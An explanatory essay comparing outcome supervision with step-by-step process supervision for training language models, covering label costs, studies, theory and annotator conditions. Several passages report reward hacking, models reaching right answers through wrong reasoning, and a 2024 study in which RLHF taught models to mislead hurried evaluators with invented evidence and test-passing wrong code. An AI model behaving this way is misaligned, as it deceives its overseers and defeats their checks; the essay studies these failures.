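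For language models, labs can collect labels in rounds. They gather comparisons of the newest model's outputs, train a new reward model, and then train the main model again. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop, though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They also limited how far the model could drift. For each response, they subtracted from the reward

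β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model).

The penalty grows when training makes a response much more likely than it was at the start. A larger β keeps the model closer to the responses people have judged, so the labels stay useful longer, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

DeepSeek had the same problem when it trained R1 to be helpful. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, the reward model's scores kept rising while the main model got worse at competitive programming.

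Step labels can also go out of date. A lab that trained its model with reinforcement learning would probably need new step labels as the model's reasoning changed, though it could keep using the same answer key. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by taking all their solutions from a single model and not training it with reinforcement learning.

### When the parts are cheaper to judge than the whole

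Outcome supervision is sometimes the more expensive option. An annotator has to know a novel to judge a summary of it. Wu and colleagues found that reading a book took over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took more than an additional hour.

They therefore broke the task into parts. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each, and a model summarized every passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarize again, and repeated this until there was one summary of the whole book. Annotators wrote or compared summaries at any level, but judged them only against the short text being summarized. This is close to what Ought meant by supervising process, although each label is a judgment of the result of a small task.

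Reading and summarizing a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. Wu and colleagues collected about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. They estimated that annotators could have summarized at most 2,000 books in the same time.

Most of the time saved comes from labeling only a sample of the parts. One comparison takes four minutes, including reading the passage, so making one for each of the 200 passages would take over 13 hours, at least as long as reading the book. But training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, plus the first summary of summaries, worked about as well as training on the whole structure. An annotator could label that much in about an hour.

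In general, judging parts is cheaper when

number of parts judged × time per part < time to judge the whole.

With an answer key, judging a final result takes almost no human time, so process supervision cannot compete on price. With a novel, judging the result takes more than 12 hours. Sampling also works only if people can judge the parts separately. A passage from a book usually makes sense by itself when it comes with summaries of what came before, but an annotator can rarely judge the seventh line of a calculation without reading the first six.

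A lab could reduce the cost of judging whole-book summaries by having each reader compare many summaries of the same book. Even with ten comparisons per book, the reading alone would take 72 minutes per comparison, and all ten labels would be about the same story. Wu and colleagues considered having each contractor write several summaries of the same book, but found it difficult to get distinct ones.

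Judging parts separately also misses some mistakes. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model summarized this as a marriage proposal, but the wider chapter shows it is an invitation to dance. An annotator who sees only the passage might accept the summary. Small errors build up as the model summarizes its own summaries, and details that seem minor in one chapter may matter later, especially in a mystery.

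Wu and colleagues still needed people to read whole books to evaluate the method. They assigned two annotators to each of 40 new books, which would take 960 hours if each reading took 12 hours. The annotators gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of six out of seven, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than those written by people.

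## What do step-by-step labels buy that answer checks do not?

On a task with an answer key, labeling the steps can take hundreds of times as many human judgments as checking the answers. The step labels might produce a model that answers more questions correctly, or one that makes fewer mistakes in reaching its correct answers. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found mainly the second benefit in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found the first a year later.

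### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. For their most outcome-based version, they prompted the model with five worked examples, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For their most process-based version, they trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. They generated 96 solutions per test problem with each version and took the most common answer. The outcome-based version got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and the process-based version got 22.3% wrong. A final answer is only one to four tokens long and a written solution is hundreds, so the outcome-based version did almost as well with far less labeled text.

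The models differed more in their reasoning. For each model, annotators read solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-based model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitating model's.

The team also paid for step labels. To stretch a limited budget, annotators labeled three solutions per problem, only for problems where the imitating model's most common answer was wrong. After the team removed about 20% of the data because of unreliable annotators or ambiguous problems, it had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. It trained a process reward model on them and used that model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the main model wrote 96 candidates and continued from the one with the highest score.

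The table shows the models trained with reinforcement learning. In every row, a reward model also chose the final solution from 96 attempts.

| Starting point | Source of the training reward | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Answer check | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Answer check | 14.2% | 3.7% |
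| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The cleanest test of the step labels comes from the models trained without reinforcement learning. Among these, trace error fell from 4.4% to 3.5% when a process reward model chose the solutions instead of an outcome reward model. The study's headline comparison, between the 12.4% trace error in the first row and the 3.8% in the last, doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the model in the last row also started from human-written solutions. Models with the same start did equally well when rewarded by answer checks or an outcome reward model.

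That difference is well within the range of disagreement between annotators. Two annotators read each solution, and the 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both marked it, or 22.8% if one was enough. Under the same two rules, the 3.8% figure would be 0.5% or 7.1%. The experiment therefore supports showing a model good written reasoning more than it supports paying people to mark the model's steps.

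### How an outcome reward model learned to check steps

Uesato and colleagues reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% by training against an outcome reward model instead of the answer key. The reward model was trained on final-answer labels, without any step labels. Yet its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time.

Their explanation is that a reward model can detect a bad step more easily than it can produce the right answer. A reward model trained on many false statements followed by wrong answers may therefore score the faulty mask solution below one with no bad steps. If the main model then trains on the highest-scoring solutions, it learns from fewer faulty ones.

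Answer checks reliably catch wrong steps only if those steps usually lead to wrong answers, which the researchers expected to be more common in mathematics than elsewhere. For example, a model trained to satisfy users might get higher ratings by manipulating them, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to favor manipulation.

Better reasoning also made it easier to tell when an answer was unreliable. The researchers let the models decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. This reduced wrong answers about fivefold for models that had imitated human solutions, but only threefold for the outcome-based model.

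### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues used models based on GPT-4, the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset, and far more human labels. To test each reward model, they had it pick one of up to 1,860 solutions that a fixed model had written for each of 500 test problems, and a program checked the final answer. A solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as a success, so these results don't measure trace error.

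Before joining the main project, annotators had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The team mixed 10 to 20 control problems into each of ten rounds of collection and dropped annotators whose label quality fell too far. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them toward one route. The team discarded about a quarter of the labels. The remaining 800,000 or so made up the training set of PRM800K, which OpenAI released publicly.

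The team mostly sent annotators convincing solutions with wrong answers, so only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the right answer, although 74% of the steps were correct. The dataset therefore contains few examples of bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, even though it had trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process model. The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%, and estimates that the same gain would otherwise have required roughly eight times as much training compute.

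The process reward model also did best on exams too recent to have been in the models' training data, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting.

### A comparison on equal terms

The two large reward models had trained on different solutions, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the labels. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues had their large process reward model stand in for annotators and label solutions for much smaller models. They made datasets with 1 to 200 solutions per problem and labeled each dataset in three ways:

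- The large reward model marked the steps up to the first mistake.
- The large reward model marked the whole solution right or wrong.
- A program checked the final answer.

Step labels produced the best reward model at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large reward model came second, ahead of answer checks, because the large model was better at detecting solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

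The comparison between the first two methods is the most informative because both use the same judge and the same solutions, so the only extra information in the step labels is where the first mistake occurs. The researchers think this location matters most on hard problems, because when nearly every solution contains an error, labeling another one wrong gives the reward model little new information.

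Using the same setup, they estimated that choosing which solutions to label, a technique called active learning, reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 2.6. They trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. Of the solutions they then selected for each problem, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. They derived the estimate by comparing the trends with and without this selection. If the ratio also held for human labels, 800,000 selected labels would be as useful as about 2.1 million random ones.

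The saving seemed to shrink in the largest dataset, where the researchers selected 200 of 1,000 solutions and so could be less selective. They also tried retraining the small reward model as labels came in, but training became unstable and the results were no better.

### Why the two studies disagreed about answers

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of data. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision became the better method as the number of labeled solutions grew. The DeepMind study fits this pattern. Its process reward model was trained on 1,560 labeled solutions, whereas its outcome reward models could use 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, or about 683,000.

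The explanation is plausible, but the OpenAI study also used harder problems and a stronger base model. Model strength is probably not the full explanation, because step labels also helped the small models. Neither study varied problem difficulty while holding the number of labels fixed.

Lightman and colleagues also claim that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. They consider process supervision safer because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. In their experiments, it also produced more correct answers. If this holds, a lab would have a commercial reason to adopt it.

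This tax doesn't include the cost of the step labels. A lab could have spent the same money on new problems or more compute. The study did not test those alternatives, or whether the gain persists under reinforcement learning.

### When outcome data should be enough

Outcome supervision might need more data because outcomes contain too little information, or because existing algorithms use that information badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the algorithms are the more likely cause.

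They consider a learner with n recorded attempts at a task, each H steps long. Every step earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total. It finds the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then uses these estimates as if annotators had provided them. The theorem limits how wrong the estimates can be when the learner uses them to predict the average reward of a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the error is at most

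H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and C measures coverage. Each pair of a situation and a step a policy could take there has a ratio, which is how often the pair occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs in the recorded data. C is the largest of these ratios. The amount of data that guarantees a given accuracy grows with H³, so doubling the number of steps, H, multiplies it by eight. This growth is substantial but polynomial, so it is much slower than growth that doubles with every added step.

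The result is surprising because errors could cancel out. An estimate might overrate the first half of every attempt and underrate the second half by the same amount, and the totals would still match. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation. If the errors before that point varied a lot between attempts, the errors after it could not cancel them all, and the totals would stop matching.

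The theorem's application to language models is doubtful because of coverage. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps. The whole sequence is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. If different routes keep leading back to the same situations, as they can for a robot moving around a room, C can stay near 2. But when a language model writes one token at a time, its situation is the entire text so far, so different texts never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts, which can be exponentially worse.

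*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, covers learners that gather their own data. Outcome feedback is again efficient under a coverage condition and some assumptions about what the learner can represent. But it can be very inefficient in other cases, even when attempts are short. The paper constructs a two-step problem in which outcome feedback requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features.

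### When the signal fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic result by treating reasoning like a production line that inspects only finished goods. Suppose we want to know from final outcomes whether an early step was good or bad. Every later step can blur the difference, because good and bad beginnings may lead to similar situations. If k steps remain after the one in question, the number of outcomes needed is at least

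(1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²).

Δ² measures how much the good and bad versions of the step differ immediately afterward. η is the largest share of that difference that can remain after each later step, and ε is the error the test allows. Because η is less than 1, the required number grows exponentially with k.

Emadi gives an example with a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1. If η is 0.9, the learner can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end, and doubling the data adds about seven more. If η is 0.7, it can go back only 32 steps, and doubling the data adds about two. Making many attempts from the same starting point doesn't help much either, because their outcomes tend to be similar. In a test on GSM8K, the correlation between outcomes was about 0.49, so even a very large number of attempts carried about as much information as two independent ones.

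The remedy is to check at intervals, so that the learner only has to trace a mistake back from the next check. If every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are best. The table applies the formula to an invented 100-step process with η = 0.7 and Δ² = 0.1, ignoring the factor (1 − ε)².

| Intermediate checks per attempt | Longest gap between checks | Minimum attempts | Total intermediate checks |
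|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 steps | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 0 |
| 3 | 25 steps | 75,000 | 220,000 |
| 9 | 10 steps | 350 | 3,200 |
| 33 | 3 steps | 29 | 960 |
| 99 | 1 step | 14 | 1,400 |

Outcome supervision has no realistic chance of working in this example, but checking every step takes slightly more checking than necessary. These numbers are minimums for answering one narrow question about one step, and training a model would take far more. Spacing out the checks may also save no work when people do the checking, since they usually have to read the steps in between. It saves more when each checkpoint makes sense by itself, as when a program should pass its tests after each stage of a repair.

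The two theories are compatible. Jia and colleagues assume good coverage, and Emadi says their result does not apply to long reasoning because coverage there gets exponentially worse with length. Their theorem is also about getting a high total reward, while Emadi's bound is about finding out whether a particular step was good. If a mistake has almost no detectable effect on the outcome, a learner can miss it and lose almost no reward. Missing it matters only to a lab that wants sound reasoning as well as correct answers.

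How much this matters in practice depends on η, which Emadi did not measure for a language model. He confirmed the rate of decay on simulated chains built to satisfy his assumptions and left estimating η from data to future work, so a lab cannot yet use the formula to decide how often to check a real model's reasoning.

### What stronger models have changed

Both experiments are dated. Their models wrote short solutions to problems that are easy by current standards, and labs have since trained much stronger reasoning models with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems without any step labels, so labs don't need such labels to get good answers in mathematics.

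Models still reach correct answers through wrong reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise check solutions from twelve open-weight models. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with wrong reasoning was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets that include olympiad-level problems. Some of that rise may come from counting missing justifications as errors. But the low rate on GSM8K suggests that the dataset, which the DeepMind team used, is unusually favorable to answer checks.

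More recent models also give correct answers with flawed reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. They did not count a plausible claim as an error just because its proof was missing.

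Outcome training can still improve reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, assuming that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and incorrect reasoning 30% of the time, and half of a model's attempts reason correctly. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. Correct reasoning earns 0.9 on average and incorrect reasoning 0.3, so training favors correct reasoning. Using another model to judge the reasoning, they also found that a 32-billion-parameter model produced sound solutions more often after outcome training.

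The push toward sound reasoning weakens as the success rates of sound reasoning and shortcuts get closer, and it reverses if a shortcut succeeds more often. Even when the push is strong, a faulty solution that reaches the right answer still gets full marks.

On some tasks a model may hardly need its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used answer checks to train small models on 40 tasks. They measured whether cutting the reasoning short changed the answer, and whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. In the main experiment, the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17, even though training generally improved accuracy. Training first on a few good worked solutions largely fixed the problem, which fits the DeepMind finding about human-written solutions.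 Adding a reward for the two measures also worked, without worked solutions.

Later work has strengthened DeepMind's finding that outcome labels can teach a model to check steps. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and another model trained by reinforcement learning judged steps better than dedicated process reward models. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write out its checks of a solution, label each step, and then judge the whole solution. They rewarded only the final judgment. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, the model scored 85.2 at finding the first mistake on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a process reward model trained on PRM800K.

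That comparison overstates the advantage of outcome labels, because the newer model already scored 60.3 before this training. Still, a gain of 25 points without any step labels is large. On tasks where an agent uses tools, the gain was much smaller, from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the correctness of the steps doesn't determine the outcome. In those cases, a lab may still need people to judge the steps.

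Longer reasoning also makes a label on the first mistake less useful. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the parts of long reasoning traces depend on one another, found that models did not use most of their wrong steps to reach the final answer. The first mistake may be in an idea that the model soon drops. To find the mistakes that affect the answer, an annotator has to work out which steps it depends on, and this extra work makes each label more expensive.

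## What happens when annotators lack the expertise or the time?

A lab with a fixed label budget can get more labels by giving annotators less time for each one, or by hiring people who know less about the subject. Both make the labels less accurate. A reward model can average out random mistakes over many labels, but if annotators tend to make the same mistakes, training can teach the main model to produce outputs that cause them.

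### Training a model to pass a hurried check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them. They chose two tasks with known correct answers, so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

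For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 16 minutes to read, so an annotator could read only about a fifth of one in that time. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests.

The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two models. No suitable set of human verdicts existed for the programs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose two because the students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The score on these two tests correlated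 with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students' verdicts did with one another's (0.59, compared with 0.63).

After training, annotators approved more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were barely more correct than before.

| | Reading, reward from similar verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
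| Annotators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first column, annotators ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain this. Low pay is also unlikely to explain it, because readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour.

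The outputs had become harder to check. The reading model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterward they could pass all three to five of the student's tests and were harder to read. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the flawed reward was probably to blame rather than reinforcement learning in general.

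The experiment is limited evidence about the effects of hurried labels. The models were small, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so we don't know how much another ten minutes would have helped. The reward model in the first column was trained on labels from people with no time limit, so that result shows that a model can learn to mislead hurried readers, but not that hurried labels cause this. The programming result is better evidence on that question because the reward imitated the few checks people made in the time they had.

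The programming reward was also verifiable, so automatic grading doesn't protect a lab from tests that someone wrote in a hurry.

Hiring more annotators for each item would not fix mistakes of this kind. If annotators are right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. But if each annotator has a 65% chance of approving a wrong answer, as in the first column, a majority of three approves it 72% of the time and a majority of nine 83%.

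### What contractors describe

People who rated Google's chatbot when it was still called Bard described similar time limits, between 60 seconds and several minutes per task, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. One complained of "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". OSNews quotes a Bloomberg report that workers without specific expertise judged answers about medication doses and state laws, and that some deadlines were as short as three minutes.

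In later accounts, annotators have longer limits but harder work. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces Varsha Bansal's September 2025 Guardian article, based on interviews with ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a company that rates AI output for Google. One annotator's limit for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of about 500 words each fell from 30 minutes to 15. Reading two such responses takes about four minutes, which leaves 11 minutes to check everything in them. A supervisor told another annotator to "just get the numbers done".

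In December 2024 Google reportedly stopped letting these contractors skip prompts outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new instruction: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Annotators were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. One worker Bansal interviewed had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, despite having no expertise in the subject. Another had to fact-check answers about astrophysics and mathematics.

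GlobalLogic has several annotators rate the same item and meet if they disagree. One annotator told Bansal that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that a label is right, and it hides the disagreement that could have helped the lab identify a difficult item.

These accounts come from a small number of workers, most of them unhappy with the job. Google says it uses the ratings in aggregate to measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, poor ratings mainly distort Google's picture of how good its products are and do less damage to training.

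Specialists at data vendors can get much more time per task, but their work is often unstable. In October 2026 硅星人Pro described a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote sample requests, ideal responses and detailed criteria for what made each response ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya which company's model she was training or what the project was for. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later.

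Her next Mercor job was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them with people practicing English. Training began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She feared that this project would disappear too, so she worked until she had to sleep. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed dozens of such workers for The Verge, writes in a passage quoted by Longreads that earning decent money requires speed, luck and meeting each platform's productivity metrics. These workers have good reason to finish quickly even when a task allows hours.

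### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Cheap labels can still be the better purchase. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared cheap labels with good ones on yes-or-no questions about language and common sense. They used hypothetical prices of $1 for a good label and $0.10 for a cheap one, and only the ratio matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones.

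The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three datasets.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, it is best to buy only cheap labels, because a few dozen accurate ones are too few to train on. With a large budget, it is best to buy only accurate labels. In between, it is best to buy enough cheap labels for the model to learn roughly what the task is, then spend the rest on accurate ones once more cheap labels would add little. At $257, the best mix is about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones, which splits the money almost evenly. At $1,025, only about 4% of the money goes to cheap labels.

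Better models seem to need fewer labels. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a few hundred good labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but not reliably for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten labels. A lab with a strong model may therefore do best with a small number of excellent labels, even on a modest budget.

This applies to tasks the model can already do, where the labels only show it which of its abilities to use. Mallen and Belrose chose to study such tasks. Teaching a model something new could take many more good labels. Their cheap labels also came from a much smaller model rather than from hurried people. If confident writing consistently misleads people, as it did the annotators in the reading experiment, cheap labels could be less useful than these results suggest.

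### Dividing a budget between answers and comparisons

A lab can also save money by asking an easier question. An annotator who can't quickly work out the right answer may still be able to tell which of two answers is closer to it. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a budget between correct answers and comparisons. They assume that two AI models have already guessed the answer for every item, and that the lab can pay for the true answer or pay less for a comparison of the two guesses. The lab wants to estimate some quantity accurately, such as the average politeness of a set of messages.

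Let ρ be the price of a true answer divided by the price of a comparison. Let s be the share of the information missing from the AI guesses that a comparison supplies. In the simplest version, where the lab chooses items at random, comparisons are worth buying when

ρ > 1/s.

If a true answer costs ten times as much as a comparison, comparisons have to supply more than a tenth of the missing information. When they do, the formulas imply that for each true answer the lab should buy

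√((ρ − 1) × s / (1 − s)) − 1

comparisons on other items. For example, take a budget of $12,000, with true answers at $10 and comparisons at $1. If a comparison supplies half the missing information, the formula gives √9 − 1 = 2. The lab should therefore buy 1,000 true answers and 2,000 comparisons. The last column below shows how much this reduces the variance of the estimate, compared with spending everything on true answers. It assumes a very large pool of items.

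| Share of missing information in a comparison | True answers | Comparisons | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 1,143 | 571 | 2% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 80% | 800 | 4,000 | 50% |

Even when comparisons cost a tenth as much as true answers, they barely help until they are quite informative. They also can't replace true answers completely. Dong and colleagues prove that if true answers contain any information that comparisons lack, the variance grows without limit as the share of true answers approaches zero.

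The researchers tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness, with guesses from two language models. For the same budget, it gave more precise estimates than buying only human scores. But they computed the comparisons from the human scores, so every comparison was correct. A tired annotator who sometimes picks the wrong guess supplies less information, which moves a lab toward the top of the table. The theory also covers statistical estimates, not language model training, so the exact split is only a rough guide for RLHF.

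### When annotators copy the AI

Many labeling platforms now show annotators an AI's suggested label and ask them to correct it. This saves time but also tempts annotators to accept every suggestion. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why paying for accuracy doesn't solve the problem.

In their simplest example, an annotator chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1 and catches that share of the AI's mistakes. The effort costs the annotator the equivalent of e²/2 dollars. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the lab pays R dollars for each correct label, the annotator does best by choosing

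e = R × p.

A lab has to pay an annotator $4 per correct label to get an effort of 0.8 when the AI is wrong 20% of the time. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the lab has to pay $80, because checking so rarely changes the result. The payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated schemes, such as random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other annotators, have the same problem if pay depends only on accuracy.

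Ordinary test items with known answers don't help much, because an annotator who copies the AI gets nearly all of them right. The solution is to plant items where the AI's suggestion is wrong and pay a bonus for correcting them. If a lab does this on 10% of items and pays $8 for each correction, the annotator's optimal effort is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, however accurate the AI is. The bonuses cost an average of 0.1 × 8 × 0.8 = $0.64 per item, on top of a fixed fee and the cost of preparing the planted items.

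Annotators must not be able to recognize the planted mistakes without checking for them. A lab can create these mistakes by altering correct AI suggestions, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural mistakes. It can also reuse real AI mistakes that people have already corrected, if it has enough of them.

Yin and colleagues combined this payment scheme with a method for choosing which items to label. In simulations, this cost about 80% less than standard methods for the same precision on an opinion survey, and about 70% less on a protein dataset. The simulated annotators followed the formula above, knew how often the AI was wrong, and always acted in their own financial interest. Real people are less predictable, so the savings could be quite different.

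The model also assumes that an annotator who tries hard enough will catch every mistake. Bonuses can make generalists read an answer about chemotherapy more carefully, but can't give them the medical knowledge to correct it. In specialist fields, the lab also needs an expert to confirm the right answer to each planted item.

### Which methods suffer most

Answer keys are the least vulnerable to weak annotators. A lab pays for only one judgment per problem, so it can afford to have one expert write the answer and another check it. But a mistake in the key affects every rollout on that problem, and tests that cover too little can lead to the kind of reward hacking that Wen and colleagues observed.

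Step labels are the hardest to buy on a tight budget, but when an annotator marks a step as wrong, a second person can quickly check that particular sentence. An annotator who reads too fast and marks nothing is a greater danger, because the lab then records every step as correct. The lab would catch some of these cases by mixing in solutions with known mistakes.

A lack of expertise or time probably harms comparisons of whole responses the most, because a choice based on style and made in a few seconds looks the same in the data as one made after an hour of checking.

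One reply is that general judgment is enough for most labels. Google made a version of this argument when it defended its no-skipping rule, telling Engadget that annotators also give useful feedback on style and format. This is reasonable when the lab wants that feedback. Someone without special training can tell whether a chatbot followed instructions or used a suitable tone with a person practicing English, which was part of Katya's second job. But the lab has to keep these ratings separate from judgments of accuracy. If it combines them in one score, a well-formatted answer with the wrong dose may score higher than a correct one.

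The reading experiment suggests that annotators' general judgment often fails because they lack time. The questions required careful reading of a passage but no specialist knowledge. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers. The annotators who approved most of the trained models' wrong answers were experienced readers too, but they had three minutes.

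## Can step labels be produced without people?

When Lightman and colleagues hired annotators to judge steps in 2023, they saw no simple way to automate the work. By the end of that year, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a method that labels steps using only a model and an answer key. Researchers call it Monte Carlo labeling, after the statistical technique of estimating a quantity by random sampling.

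To label a step, the method cuts the solution off after that step. A model then writes several continuations, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is "correct" if at least one does.

The table applies this to the mask problem, where the right answer is 12, with invented counts for eight continuations per step.

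| Step | Is it right? | Continuations that reach 12 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He uses 2 × 3 = 6 masks a day" | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | Correct |
| "He uses 2 + 3 = 5 masks a day" | No | 3 | 0.375 | Correct |
| "There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 masks" | No | 8 | 1 | Correct |

In the second row, five continuations double the five masks and reach 10. The other three correct the figure to six, since Tyrion changes his mask twice on each of three trips, and reach 12. The faulty step therefore gets a hard label of correct, because later text repaired the error. The false statement in the third row doesn't affect the arithmetic, so it needs no repair, and the step gets a higher soft label than the correct step in the first row.

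Correct steps can also be labeled incorrect. If a problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 10% of the time, even from a correct step, all eight continuations from that step will fail 43% of the time.

Sampling more continuations reduces that problem but makes hard labels more likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing a wrong step, the step passes 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. Evidence from Wang and colleagues, who labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand, is consistent with this. Hard labels from four continuations matched theirs 86% of the time, but the match got worse with more continuations.

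The method replaces human time with computation. For a ten-step solution, generating eight continuations from every step produces about 360 new steps, or 36 times the length of the original. For a 100-step solution, it produces about 400 times the original length. Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions this way and used the resulting process reward model to train Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when they used an outcome reward model.

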